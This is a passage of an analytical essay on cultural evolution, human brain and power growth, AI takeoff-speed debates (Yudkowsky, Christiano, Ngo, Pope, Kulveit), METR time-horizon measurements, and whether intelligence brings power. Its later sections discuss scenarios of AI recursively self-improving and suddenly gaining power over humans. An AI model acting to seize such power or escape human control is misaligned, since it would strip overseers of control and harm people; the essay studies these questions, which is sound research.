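In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd, Kline and colleagues (2016) reply that several of the negative studies used much the same data and counted the wrong people. *N* is the number of people who learn from each other, which can be much larger than a single community. The negative studies treated groups of foragers in western North America as separate populations, although these groups traded widely and some shared a currency of shells. The head counts were also unreliable. Of 15 groups that Henrich and colleagues could check against another source, only one had a matching figure, and one group had 360 people in the first source and 3,900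 in the other.

These are good reasons to discount the negative results, but they also make the theory harder to test. If a census does not measure *N*, researchers need another way to measure how many people share ideas, and Kline and Boyd could only classify contact as high or low. Without a better measure, a supporter can explain away any small group with complex tools by saying it must have had more contact than we know about.

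Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, cite a study of American patents between 1880 and 1940, in which counties with more people produced more inventions per person. Inventive people may have moved to those counties, however. The researchers faced a similar problem in measuring the effect of diversity, so they compared people with the same surname and found that they patented more in counties with a greater variety of surnames. This makes it less likely that the difference comes entirely from the inventors, though people who share a surname can still differ in ability.

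### Whom people copy

The model also assumes that every learner can find and copy the best person. Henrich accepts that this is unrealistic but says a more realistic assumption would strengthen his argument, because learners who choose less well would lose skills even sooner. In another version, only a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. This multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by *p*, which slows change but doesn't alter the number of people needed to hold skill steady. This version assumes that learning from parents causes no loss of skill on average.

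Vaesen and colleagues reply that people in small societies may learn almost entirely from their parents, or copy whatever most people do. In simulations, neither way of learning produced a link between population size and skill. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read's answer to Henrich, similarly accepts the mathematics but disputes an assumption needed to apply it to real foragers.

The evidence on how people learn mostly favours Henrich here. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. In Fiji, people tend to learn first from their families and later from others, especially for skills in which some people are much better than average. The model requires only some learners to copy someone better than their parents.

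One study in Tonga estimated *α* and *β* from women learning a difficult weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that the estimates make loss quite plausible if the teachers are not skilled enough. The technique had already died out after European contact, and weavers had to begin reconstructing it from a tattered piece in a museum.

### Experiments on group size

Experimenters can set the number of people who share ideas instead of having to guess it. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, had 366 people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. A good net earned more than an arrowhead, but nets were easier to get wrong. Between rounds, players could see the others' scores and study one person's design.

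Larger groups improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both the arrowhead and the net. Small groups were much more likely to give up the net and rely on arrowheads, as Henrich's theory predicts. In a similar experiment with image editing and knot tying, people who had five others to learn from also kept more skill than people who had only one.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with 543 Australian students and paper planes. The students worked in chains of eight generations, with one, two or four students in each generation. Each student looked at every plane from the previous generation and then built one. With one student per generation, flights became 1.21 metres longer over the eight generations. With two or four, there was no clear improvement. Students who worked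 alone and built eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres, though they had far more practice.

The larger groups began with an advantage, since the best of four first planes usually flew further than a single one. Students in every condition tended to copy the planes that flew well. But the more planes they saw, the less closely their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs were too many to remember. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, players could ignore everyone except the most successful person.

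In terms of Henrich's equation, having more people to learn from seems to have increased both *α* and *N*. A large population is then useful only if its members can identify someone worth copying, whether by their own judgement or with the help of reputations and scores. The experimental groups were also tiny compared with the hundreds of learners in the Tasmanian example. The experiments show that group size can matter, but not how much it mattered in Tasmania over thousands of years.

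Closer connections do not always help either. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that if everyone quickly copies the best current design, nobody develops an alternative that starts out worse but might eventually be better. They give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T was cheaper and had a longer range, and electric cars then largely vanished from American roads for a century.

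### A wheel that improved without understanding

In Henrich's model, skill can rise even if no one knows why one net is better than another. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. They gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to position the weights to make the wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The participants were arranged in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each.

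The wheels became considerably faster along the chains. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, people at the end of a chain did no better than people at the beginning. They had inherited a good wheel without learning why it was good, much as later Greenland hunters inherited the kayak keel.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did not improve understanding overall. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and on how they are balanced at the start. People who inherited a theory about one of these factors tended to learn less about the other, because they tried fewer kinds of arrangement.

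Other researchers doubt that understanding matters so little. Osiurak and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved. They think people reason about what they copy, and so take ideas from another person's design instead of just reproducing it. The wheel is also unusually easy to improve by trial and error, because it has only four parts to move and participants learned its exact speed after every attempt. A person building a kayak has many more choices to make and may wait months to learn whether they were good.

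Outside the laboratory, people seem to be somewhere in between. Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) questioned Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania, who understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not all. Even partial understanding could help a great deal, because a bowmaker who knows why a bow must bend evenly can notice and correct a bad copy, which lowers *α*. But the inherited theories about the wheel made people's attempts less varied, which would lower *β*. A population with more understanding could therefore be better at preserving its bow design but slower to find a different one.

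## How fast human power grew, and whether AI power could grow as suddenly

In Henrich's model, skills improve or decline a little in each generation. Over the whole of human history, the growth of human power looks more abrupt. It was slow for hundreds of thousands of years and very rapid in the last few thousand. Some forecasters expect AI systems to follow a similar path, improving for years without gaining much power until a fairly small further improvement lets them quickly overtake humans. Others think human power grew suddenly for reasons that do not apply to AI.

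### Brains first, power later

All the dates in this table are approximate, and the earlier ones change as people find new fossils.

| Years ago | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6–7 million | The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separate, with brains of perhaps 400 cm³ |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 1.9 million | *Homo erectus* appears, with brains of 600 to 1,100 cm³ |
| 300,000 | Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, with brains about as large as ours (1,350 cm³) |
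| 60,000–50,000 | *Homo sapiens* spreads from Africa across Asia |
| 50,000–10,000 | Most large mammals disappear from Australia and the Americas |
| 12,000 | Farming begins, when there are only a few million people |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 250 | Industry begins, with fewer than a billion people |
| Today | More than 8 billion people |

Farming began in the last 4 per cent of our species' existence and industry in the last 0.1 per cent, so most of the growth in human power came long after most of the growth in brain size. Neanderthals also don't fit a simple link between brain size and power. Their brains were at least as large as ours, yet they died out about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through their territory.

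Brain size is a crude measure. The earliest *Homo sapiens* had longer, lower braincases than ours, and the rounder modern shape developed gradually until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the organisation of the brain may have changed too. But that change can't explain farming or industry. The ancestors of some peoples in southern Africa separated from the rest of humanity well over 100,000 years ago, and people from both lineages can learn to read or program a computer. Their common ancestors probably already had this capacity, very long before anyone built a city.

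Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* that wild land mammals now weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, and wild marine mammals about 40 million. People weigh about 390 million tonnes, and livestock and other domesticated mammals about 630 million. People and their domesticated mammals therefore outweigh wild land mammals by about fifty to one. This is evidence of human power because people determined which mammals would be numerous. Weight alone would not be evidence of power, since livestock outweigh people but do not control them.

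### Chapman's claim and the extinction record

In *Better without AI* (2023), David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses this timeline against the second-species argument. He writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees", and that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution. If he is right, humans gained no power from their intelligence for most of our species' history.

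The disappearance of large mammals is the main evidence against him, because most of it happened before farming. In *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*, Barnosky and colleagues (2004) reported the share of genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals over 44 kilograms that died out on each continent. Africa lost 18 per cent and Eurasia 36 per cent, but North America lost 72 per cent, South America 83 per cent and Australia 88 per cent. The closest parallel among chimpanzees is at Ngogo in Uganda, where chimpanzees hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the local monkey population collapsed.

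Hunters may not have caused all of these losses. Many of the American species vanished near the end of the last ice age, when the climate was changing fast. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) compared radiocarbon dates for large North American animals with records of temperature and human numbers, and found that the animals' decline matched changes in the climate but not the growth of the human population. Archaeologists have also found few North American sites where people clearly killed any of the lost species. In Africa, Faith and colleagues (2018) found that very large plant-eaters began declining more than four million years ago, long before anyone could have hunted them.

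Climate explains the worldwide pattern less well. Most of the extinct species had survived earlier ice ages and warm periods. Australia lost its giant marsupials about 30,000 years before the Americas lost their mammoths and ground sloths, and in both places the extinctions followed the arrival of people. Ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after the mainland species died out, until people reached those islands.

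New Zealand is the clearest case. People arrived there in about 1300, when the climate was fairly stable, and exterminated all nine species of moa, a group of large flightless birds. Holdaway and colleagues (2014) estimated that this took about 150 years and that New Zealand had less than one person per hundred square kilometres when moa hunting peaked. The moa were unusually easy prey because no mammal had hunted them before people arrived.

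Chapman's claim is therefore probably wrong about the last 50,000 years. It is more plausible for the first 250,000, when small human populations had no comparable effect on other species. But even then the comparison with chimpanzees goes too far. At Schöningen in Germany, archaeologists found wooden spears between 200,000 and 300,000 years old among the bones of butchered horses. An earlier human species made the spears, and chimpanzees do not hunt anything nearly as large as a horse.

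Chapman has a stronger case when he says that the Industrial Revolution did not come from an increase in innate intelligence. The extinctions are also a reason to qualify Harari's emphasis on cooperation among millions of strangers, because small bands with spears, fire and hunting skills passed down through generations could probably destroy whole species, though it took them centuries or millennia.

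### Why brains grew

If culture brought most of this power, we still need to know why brains grew so large before farming, writing or cities existed. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) investigated this with a mathematical model in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. In the model, a growing female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive organs and the rest of her body. A larger brain uses more energy, but it also lets her learn skills for obtaining energy.

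She uses these skills to get food alone, to get food with others, to compete against another individual, or to compete as part of a group against another group. The researchers varied the mix of these challenges and calculated what size of brain and body would evolve. The sizes matched those of real humans when 60 per cent of the challenges involved getting food alone, 30 per cent involved getting food with others, and 10 per cent involved competition between groups, while competition between individuals was unimportant.

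More cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and did not need larger brains of their own. Human-sized brains also required extra skill to remain useful, even to someone who was already skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, because a child among skilled adults always has more to learn.

These percentages describe the challenges people faced in the model, not how much of human intelligence each kind produced. The model also does not explicitly represent culture, so culture's role is an interpretation. Still, the result fits the Arctic and nardoo examples, in which the main difficulty was getting food from a hostile environment, and is consistent with Boyd and colleagues' view that culture favoured larger brains.

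### Yudkowsky's argument from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the fossil record to estimate how much an AI could gain by improving itself. If each increase in intelligence were much harder than the one before, each should have taken evolution far longer. By his figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that choosing other fossils could give different intervals, but says that brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period. Human brains are also only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

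He adds an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking had been of little use, evolution would have kept the energy saving and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used.

Yudkowsky argues that stronger selection for intelligence in later hominids could have hidden only a limited amount of any growing difficulty in improving the brain. A mutation that increases reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to a whole population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln *N* / *s* generations if it does. In a population of 10,000 with 25-year generations, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 46,000 years. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the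 chance is 0.2 per cent and the time is about 460,000 years. If improvements to the brain had become much less useful, brain evolution would almost have stopped.

Evolution improved brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate. An AI that did AI research would improve the researcher itself, so each gain would speed up the next. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one other to split, and grows if it causes more than one. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall unless it got outside help or to grow very rapidly. He thought the range between these outcomes could be narrow.

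The weakest part of the argument is the link between brains and power. The biology is good evidence that somewhat better brains kept giving hominids somewhat more surviving children. But human power grew most dramatically after brains had stopped growing, so that growth is little evidence about the returns on better brains. Yudkowsky also argues that if improvements had become steadily harder, other species should nearly have caught up with our species, and none has. But Neanderthals and several other human species did come close, and they disappeared only in the last 100,000 years or so.

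### Christiano's reply and Ngo's test of it

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied to this use of evolution in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where "takeoff" means AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that chimpanzee evolution is "not primarily selecting for making and using technology" (quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020)). Evolution favors traits that help individuals now, and a chimpanzee gains little by passing on knowledge that will help its species thousands of years later. Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at culture may therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once those changes became useful to individuals, culture improved quickly.

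AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, someone will probably try it early, so Christiano expected usefulness to grow fairly steadily. But traits that evolution isn't selecting for can change suddenly as a side effect, while those it selects for change gradually. He thought the same was true of technology, so abilities that developers weren't aiming for could still grow suddenly.

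Ngo tested this reply by estimating two probabilities. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will keep finding all the simple changes that would make AI much more useful.

On the first question, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He gave a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not select for culture directly. For example, a speaker gains nothing from language without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. But Ngo noted that animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often beginning among relatives, and language could have begun the same way. He gave 15 per cent to another explanation, that advanced cultural skills are too complex for animals without other human abilities.

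The remaining 40 per cent went to the possibility that culture is not very useful until a species is already good at other things. One reason is that copying errors add up. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first bad copy comes in the tenth generation on average. At 95 per cent it comes in the twentieth, and at 99 per cent in the hundredth. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore make a skill last many more generations. If this explanation is right, the sudden rise in human power came from the nature of culture and not from a gap in what evolution had selected for, and AI developers might see similar jumps however carefully they work.

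Ngo's doubts about the second question came partly from the history of AI. Many researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in 1969, but these networks later became the basis of modern AI. Developers also understand little of what happens inside the systems they train. They may be unable to train directly for the abilities they want, because some are hard to measure. They might instead train an AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that its skills carry over to others. The results could then surprise them even if they intended to build something useful.

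One reader pointed out that if Christiano's reply needs a "yes" to both questions, and the questions are independent, it has only a 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo changed his own views much less than that, because each further reply to a reply leaves out more of what matters. Another reader objected that a "yes" to the first question might make sudden AI progress more likely, because it would mean simple changes can produce great leaps. Ngo then restated the question as a thought experiment. Suppose someone bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect them to progress much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting another sudden rise.

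### A step taken only once

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research group Epoch AI, argued that Henrich's account of human success makes a sudden AI takeover less likely. He was commenting on a debate about AI takeoff speeds that Yudkowsky and Christiano published in November 2021. Barnett called cultural accumulation a "zero-to-one discontinuity". A species can go for millions of years without accumulating knowledge, and once it can do so even slightly, its power grows enormously. That leap comes from starting to accumulate knowledge, which people have already done, so an AI that accumulates it somewhat faster than people would not get the same leap.

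Barnett also pointed out that humans built their culture apart from other animals, while a slightly superhuman AI would join an existing human economy. He expected it to resemble a brilliant professor or an easily copied worker, and to speed up technology for everyone without creating a separate civilisation.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument in 2013. He accepted that humans might have crossed a threshold when they began to share knowledge, but doubted that we are far past it. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every child has to learn from the beginning. AI systems might copy whole skills directly, or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also asked why the printing press seemed to have such large effects, so long after speech and writing, if the first small amount of sharing had brought most of the benefit.

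That is a fair objection to the claim that little remains to be gained, but a weaker one to Barnett's forecast, because printing changed whole societies over centuries and did not give any single printer the power of a civilisation. However, Barnett's argument covers only an AI slightly better than humans. It does not rule out rapid growth in the power of an AI that is already much better than humans at preserving and combining knowledge.

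Another participant imitated Yudkowsky's reasoning with some arithmetic. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago, and the time since then is roughly 0.05 per cent of the history of life. The same share of the 65 years since AI research began is under two weeks, so an AI comparable to *Homo erectus* might precede one comparable to us by only that long. Yudkowsky thought it a good imitation. There is no reason to expect AI research to follow evolution's proportions, but the example shows that a process with intermediate stages can still leave almost no time to react to them.

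### What animals lose when they die

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a more specific explanation of why human abilities grew so suddenly. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad increase in an AI's abilities. Over their lives, the animals of one generation together take many billions of steps of learning, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only slightly different genes. Pope thinks human abilities grew suddenly because culture let humans pass some of their learning on.

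AI training keeps adjusting the same network, so later learning builds on earlier learning. The network also begins with a large part of what humans have written down. Developers don't train a million networks, pick the best and then delete what all of them learned. Pope thinks AI therefore has no comparable waste to eliminate, so the human leap is not evidence that AI will make a similar one.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, replied later that year that Pope had misdescribed evolution. Animals have many ways to pass on what they acquire during their lives, including teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees the same thing done. Kulveit sees this as a large existing capacity for imitation, and finds it suspicious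 that such a capacity would have evolved while most of its benefit went unused.

Kulveit proposes that the important step was the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread, change and compete much as genes do. Cultural evolution led to fire and the division of labour much faster than genetic evolution could have. It could have started without any increase in how much information people could pass on. To illustrate this, he imagines that one exact string of 128 binary digits gave anyone who repeated it a 50 per cent reproductive advantage. Our ancestors could easily have passed on such a short string, but nothing would have happened until someone stumbled on it, and then the change would have been abrupt.

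The bees and chimpanzees learned from trained demonstrators, which supports Kulveit's point that social learning is much older than humans. But animals that can imitate actions can't necessarily pass on knowledge in general, and the chimpanzees with the three-stage puzzle box shared very little. One reader similarly objected that no animal can pass on much about the world without language. Kulveit answered that language would be the kind of invention he had in mind, since it might have appeared fairly suddenly and made many other inventions possible.

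Kulveit also doubts that AI has escaped the limit Pope describes. He notes that if someone explains something new to a chatbot, the explanation is lost when they open a new conversation. Training has preserved a great deal, but most of what a chatbot works out for one user is not available to the next. His main conclusion is that we do not understand the origin of human culture well enough to predict whether AI will make a sudden leap.

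### What AI progress in 2025 and 2026 shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the best-known measurements of how fast they are improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR finds out how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to predict how often an AI succeeds at tasks of each length. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, always failed at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always succeeded at another third.

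The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

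From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. It doubled faster towards the end, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026 the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

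The individual figures are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it is much easier for an AI to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rate of growth seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent.

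Christiano's prediction of fairly steady progress does well on this measure. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having thought that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. Steady growth with a short doubling time can still surprise people. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

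Time horizons also measure skill rather than power, and the two can grow at different rates. Human hunting skills probably improved gradually over many thousands of years, but people gained power over the moa suddenly, when they landed in New Zealand. AI could likewise improve steadily at the tasks developers care about and still gain power suddenly, for example when it first became reliable enough to run something important without supervision. Christiano allows for this when he distinguishes what developers aim for from everything else.

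Evidence from inside an AI company gives some support to Yudkowsky's chain reaction. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

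Whether the acceleration will feed on itself is a separate question. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three: whether better AI systems provide much more research labour, whether more labour produces more research or researchers run out of computing power for experiments, and whether more research produces much better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, the second stronger but still doubtful, and the third slightly stronger. He concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but "could go either way".

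These findings fit Yudkowsky's idea that AI research can speed itself up, but not his expectation that it would either get stuck or break through. For about a year, AI has noticeably accelerated its own development while still depending on human researchers. He could reply that a year is a short time and that the breakthrough may be close. His comparison with brains has also held up badly in one respect, because AI progress has so far depended on much larger increases in hardware than hominid evolution did. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers were increasing the computing power for training the largest models four- to fivefold every year, which is more than the entire growth in brain size since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

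Ngo's worry about abilities that are hard to measure also looks justified. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes estimates, based on METR's measure, of how long a task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, and compares them with data from inside two AI companies. The estimated lengths were 33 times those found in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those found in Google's.

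This gap could make AI's effects more gradual, because people can do the parts of a job that the AI does badly. Ngo mentioned this possibility in 2020, and pointed out that animals have no such help. But if the missing skills were the last obstacle to replacing people in some kind of work, an AI that acquired them could have a sudden effect even if the skills had improved slowly.

So far, AI has mostly been an addition to companies and research groups that people run, as Barnett predicted. But his prediction was about systems only slightly better than humans, and current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A harder test of his prediction will come if AI systems take over research from start to finish.

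The record doesn't settle the dispute between Pope and Kulveit. Pope would expect steady progress if AI training had no waste left to eliminate, but we would also see steady progress before a change in how AI learns. Chatbots now have far more conversations than any group of people could, but keep little of what they work out in them. If developers found a reliable way for every copy of a model to learn from all the others' experience, AI would begin to accumulate knowledge much as humans did. The earlier trend could not show how fast progress would be after that change.

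## Whether the most intelligent people hold the most power

An AI, however capable, would have to gain power in a world that people already run, and it isn't obvious that intelligence decides which people have power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Twitter in 2023 that the main fallacy in the debate about AI risk is equating intelligence with dominance, because even among humans "it's not the smartest among us who dominate the others".

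LeCun added that the smartest people are not the ones who *want* to dominate either. He thinks humans evolved this desire as a social species with hierarchies, and that people can build AI without it. Such an AI would resemble a brilliant member of a politician's staff who doesn't want the politician's job. This second claim is about what an AI would want, so it could be true even if intelligence were the main source of power. One critic replied that dictators often start as staff. Stalin, for example, rose through the post of general secretary of the Communist Party, which looked like office work but let him choose who got other posts.

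In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people are not the most powerful, since physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go mislead us, because they reward clever strategy and leave out most of what gives people power. In his view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many others to collaborate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he heads as legitimate, not because of what his brain could do in isolation.

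That describes a president's power well, but it doesn't explain how someone becomes president. One reader of the essay asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could be elected president. If intelligence helps people win trust and authority, it could still be an important cause of power.

### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Swedish military records allow a partial test. For decades, nearly all Swedish men took an examination at about 18, with a written test of reasoning and an interview with a psychologist. The army scored both the test and the interview from 1 to 9, with one point equal to about half a standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and is 15 points on an IQ test. Researchers have linked these scores to the men's later careers.

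*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations (about 10 IQ points) above the population average on the reasoning test, and members of parliament scored 0.84 (about 13 points) above it. Mayors scored higher than councillors, who scored higher than candidates who failed to win a council seat. The table gives average scores and yearly earnings for 2011. The population averages over the whole period were 5.1 for reasoning and 5.3 for leadership, the researchers' name for the psychologist's score.

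| Men in 2011 | Reasoning | Leadership | Earnings (thousand kronor, whole group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

LeCun is right that the people in charge are not the smartest. Doctors outscore members of parliament by about half a standard deviation, and the economists who advise governments outscore the politicians who run them. But the politicians are clearly above average, and family background does not explain most of their lead. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings, the politicians' lead in reasoning over their siblings was 70 per cent as large as their lead over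 the general population.

If the scores of members of parliament follow the same bell curve as everyone else's, shifted upwards by 0.84 standard deviations, a man in the top 2 per cent for reasoning is about five times as likely as an average man to be in parliament. His chance is still far below one in a thousand, because Sweden has only 349 seats. Intelligence can therefore greatly improve a person's chances of holding political power, even though nearly all highly intelligent people hold none.

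Business leaders show a similar pattern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), studied 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom about 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a large company, with assets above about 1.3 billion dollars, scored higher than 83 per cent of men on cognitive ability and 92 per cent on the psychologist's assessment, and he was taller than 74 per cent. These executives stood out more for their intelligence than for their height, whereas Patel suspects that extreme power may be more closely related to height than to abstract intelligence. However, running a company gives a person much less power than running a country. In the researchers' model, an extra centimetre of height improved a man's chance of becoming a chief executive about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

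A supporter of the second-species argument could object that the reasoning test is too narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares count charisma as intelligence, and the psychologists' interviews assessed traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The relationship is stronger when all three measures are combined, with the median head of a large company in the top 5 per cent. But managers who had a better combination than this and did not head a large company during the seven years of the study outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as other men, and the three traits explained only about a tenth of this premium. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

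The Swedish studies are limited as evidence about power because the test scores cover only men, and position and pay are rough measures of how much a person can decide for others. The reasoning and leadership scores are also not independent. Dal Bó and colleagues report that only men with at least an average reasoning score were evaluated for leadership, and that the psychologist saw the reasoning result first.

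Grace reaches a similar view from American evidence. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become very successful through their minds, such as novelists and comedians, succeed by displaying their abilities to an audience, while engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect people who use it to make decisions to do at least as well as those who display it. But she allows that the difference may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

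### The highest earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. This suggests that intelligence stops mattering at the very top, even though small differences in judgement there affect thousands of people.

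Luck can produce such a plateau. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely, so a lucky start can take someone of moderate ability very far. Suppose 30 per cent of 20 exceptional people reach the top, but only 3 per cent of 1,000 merely able people do. The exceptional people are ten times as likely to succeed, yet 30 of the 36 people at the top are merely able.

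The plateau does not appear in neighbouring Finland and Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country. Ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. The top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, but some high-scoring men earned very little.

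*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), an earlier note on the Finnish data, compared them with the Swedish results. The two countries looked remarkably similar except among the top tenth of earners, and Terviö called the reason for that difference a mystery. The results differ in the shape of the relationship but not in its overall strength, since top earners in all three countries score on average roughly one standard deviation above ordinary men. In Finland that put them around the 80th percentile, which means many more men scored above that level than there were places in the top 1 per cent.

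### Intelligent individuals and intelligent countries

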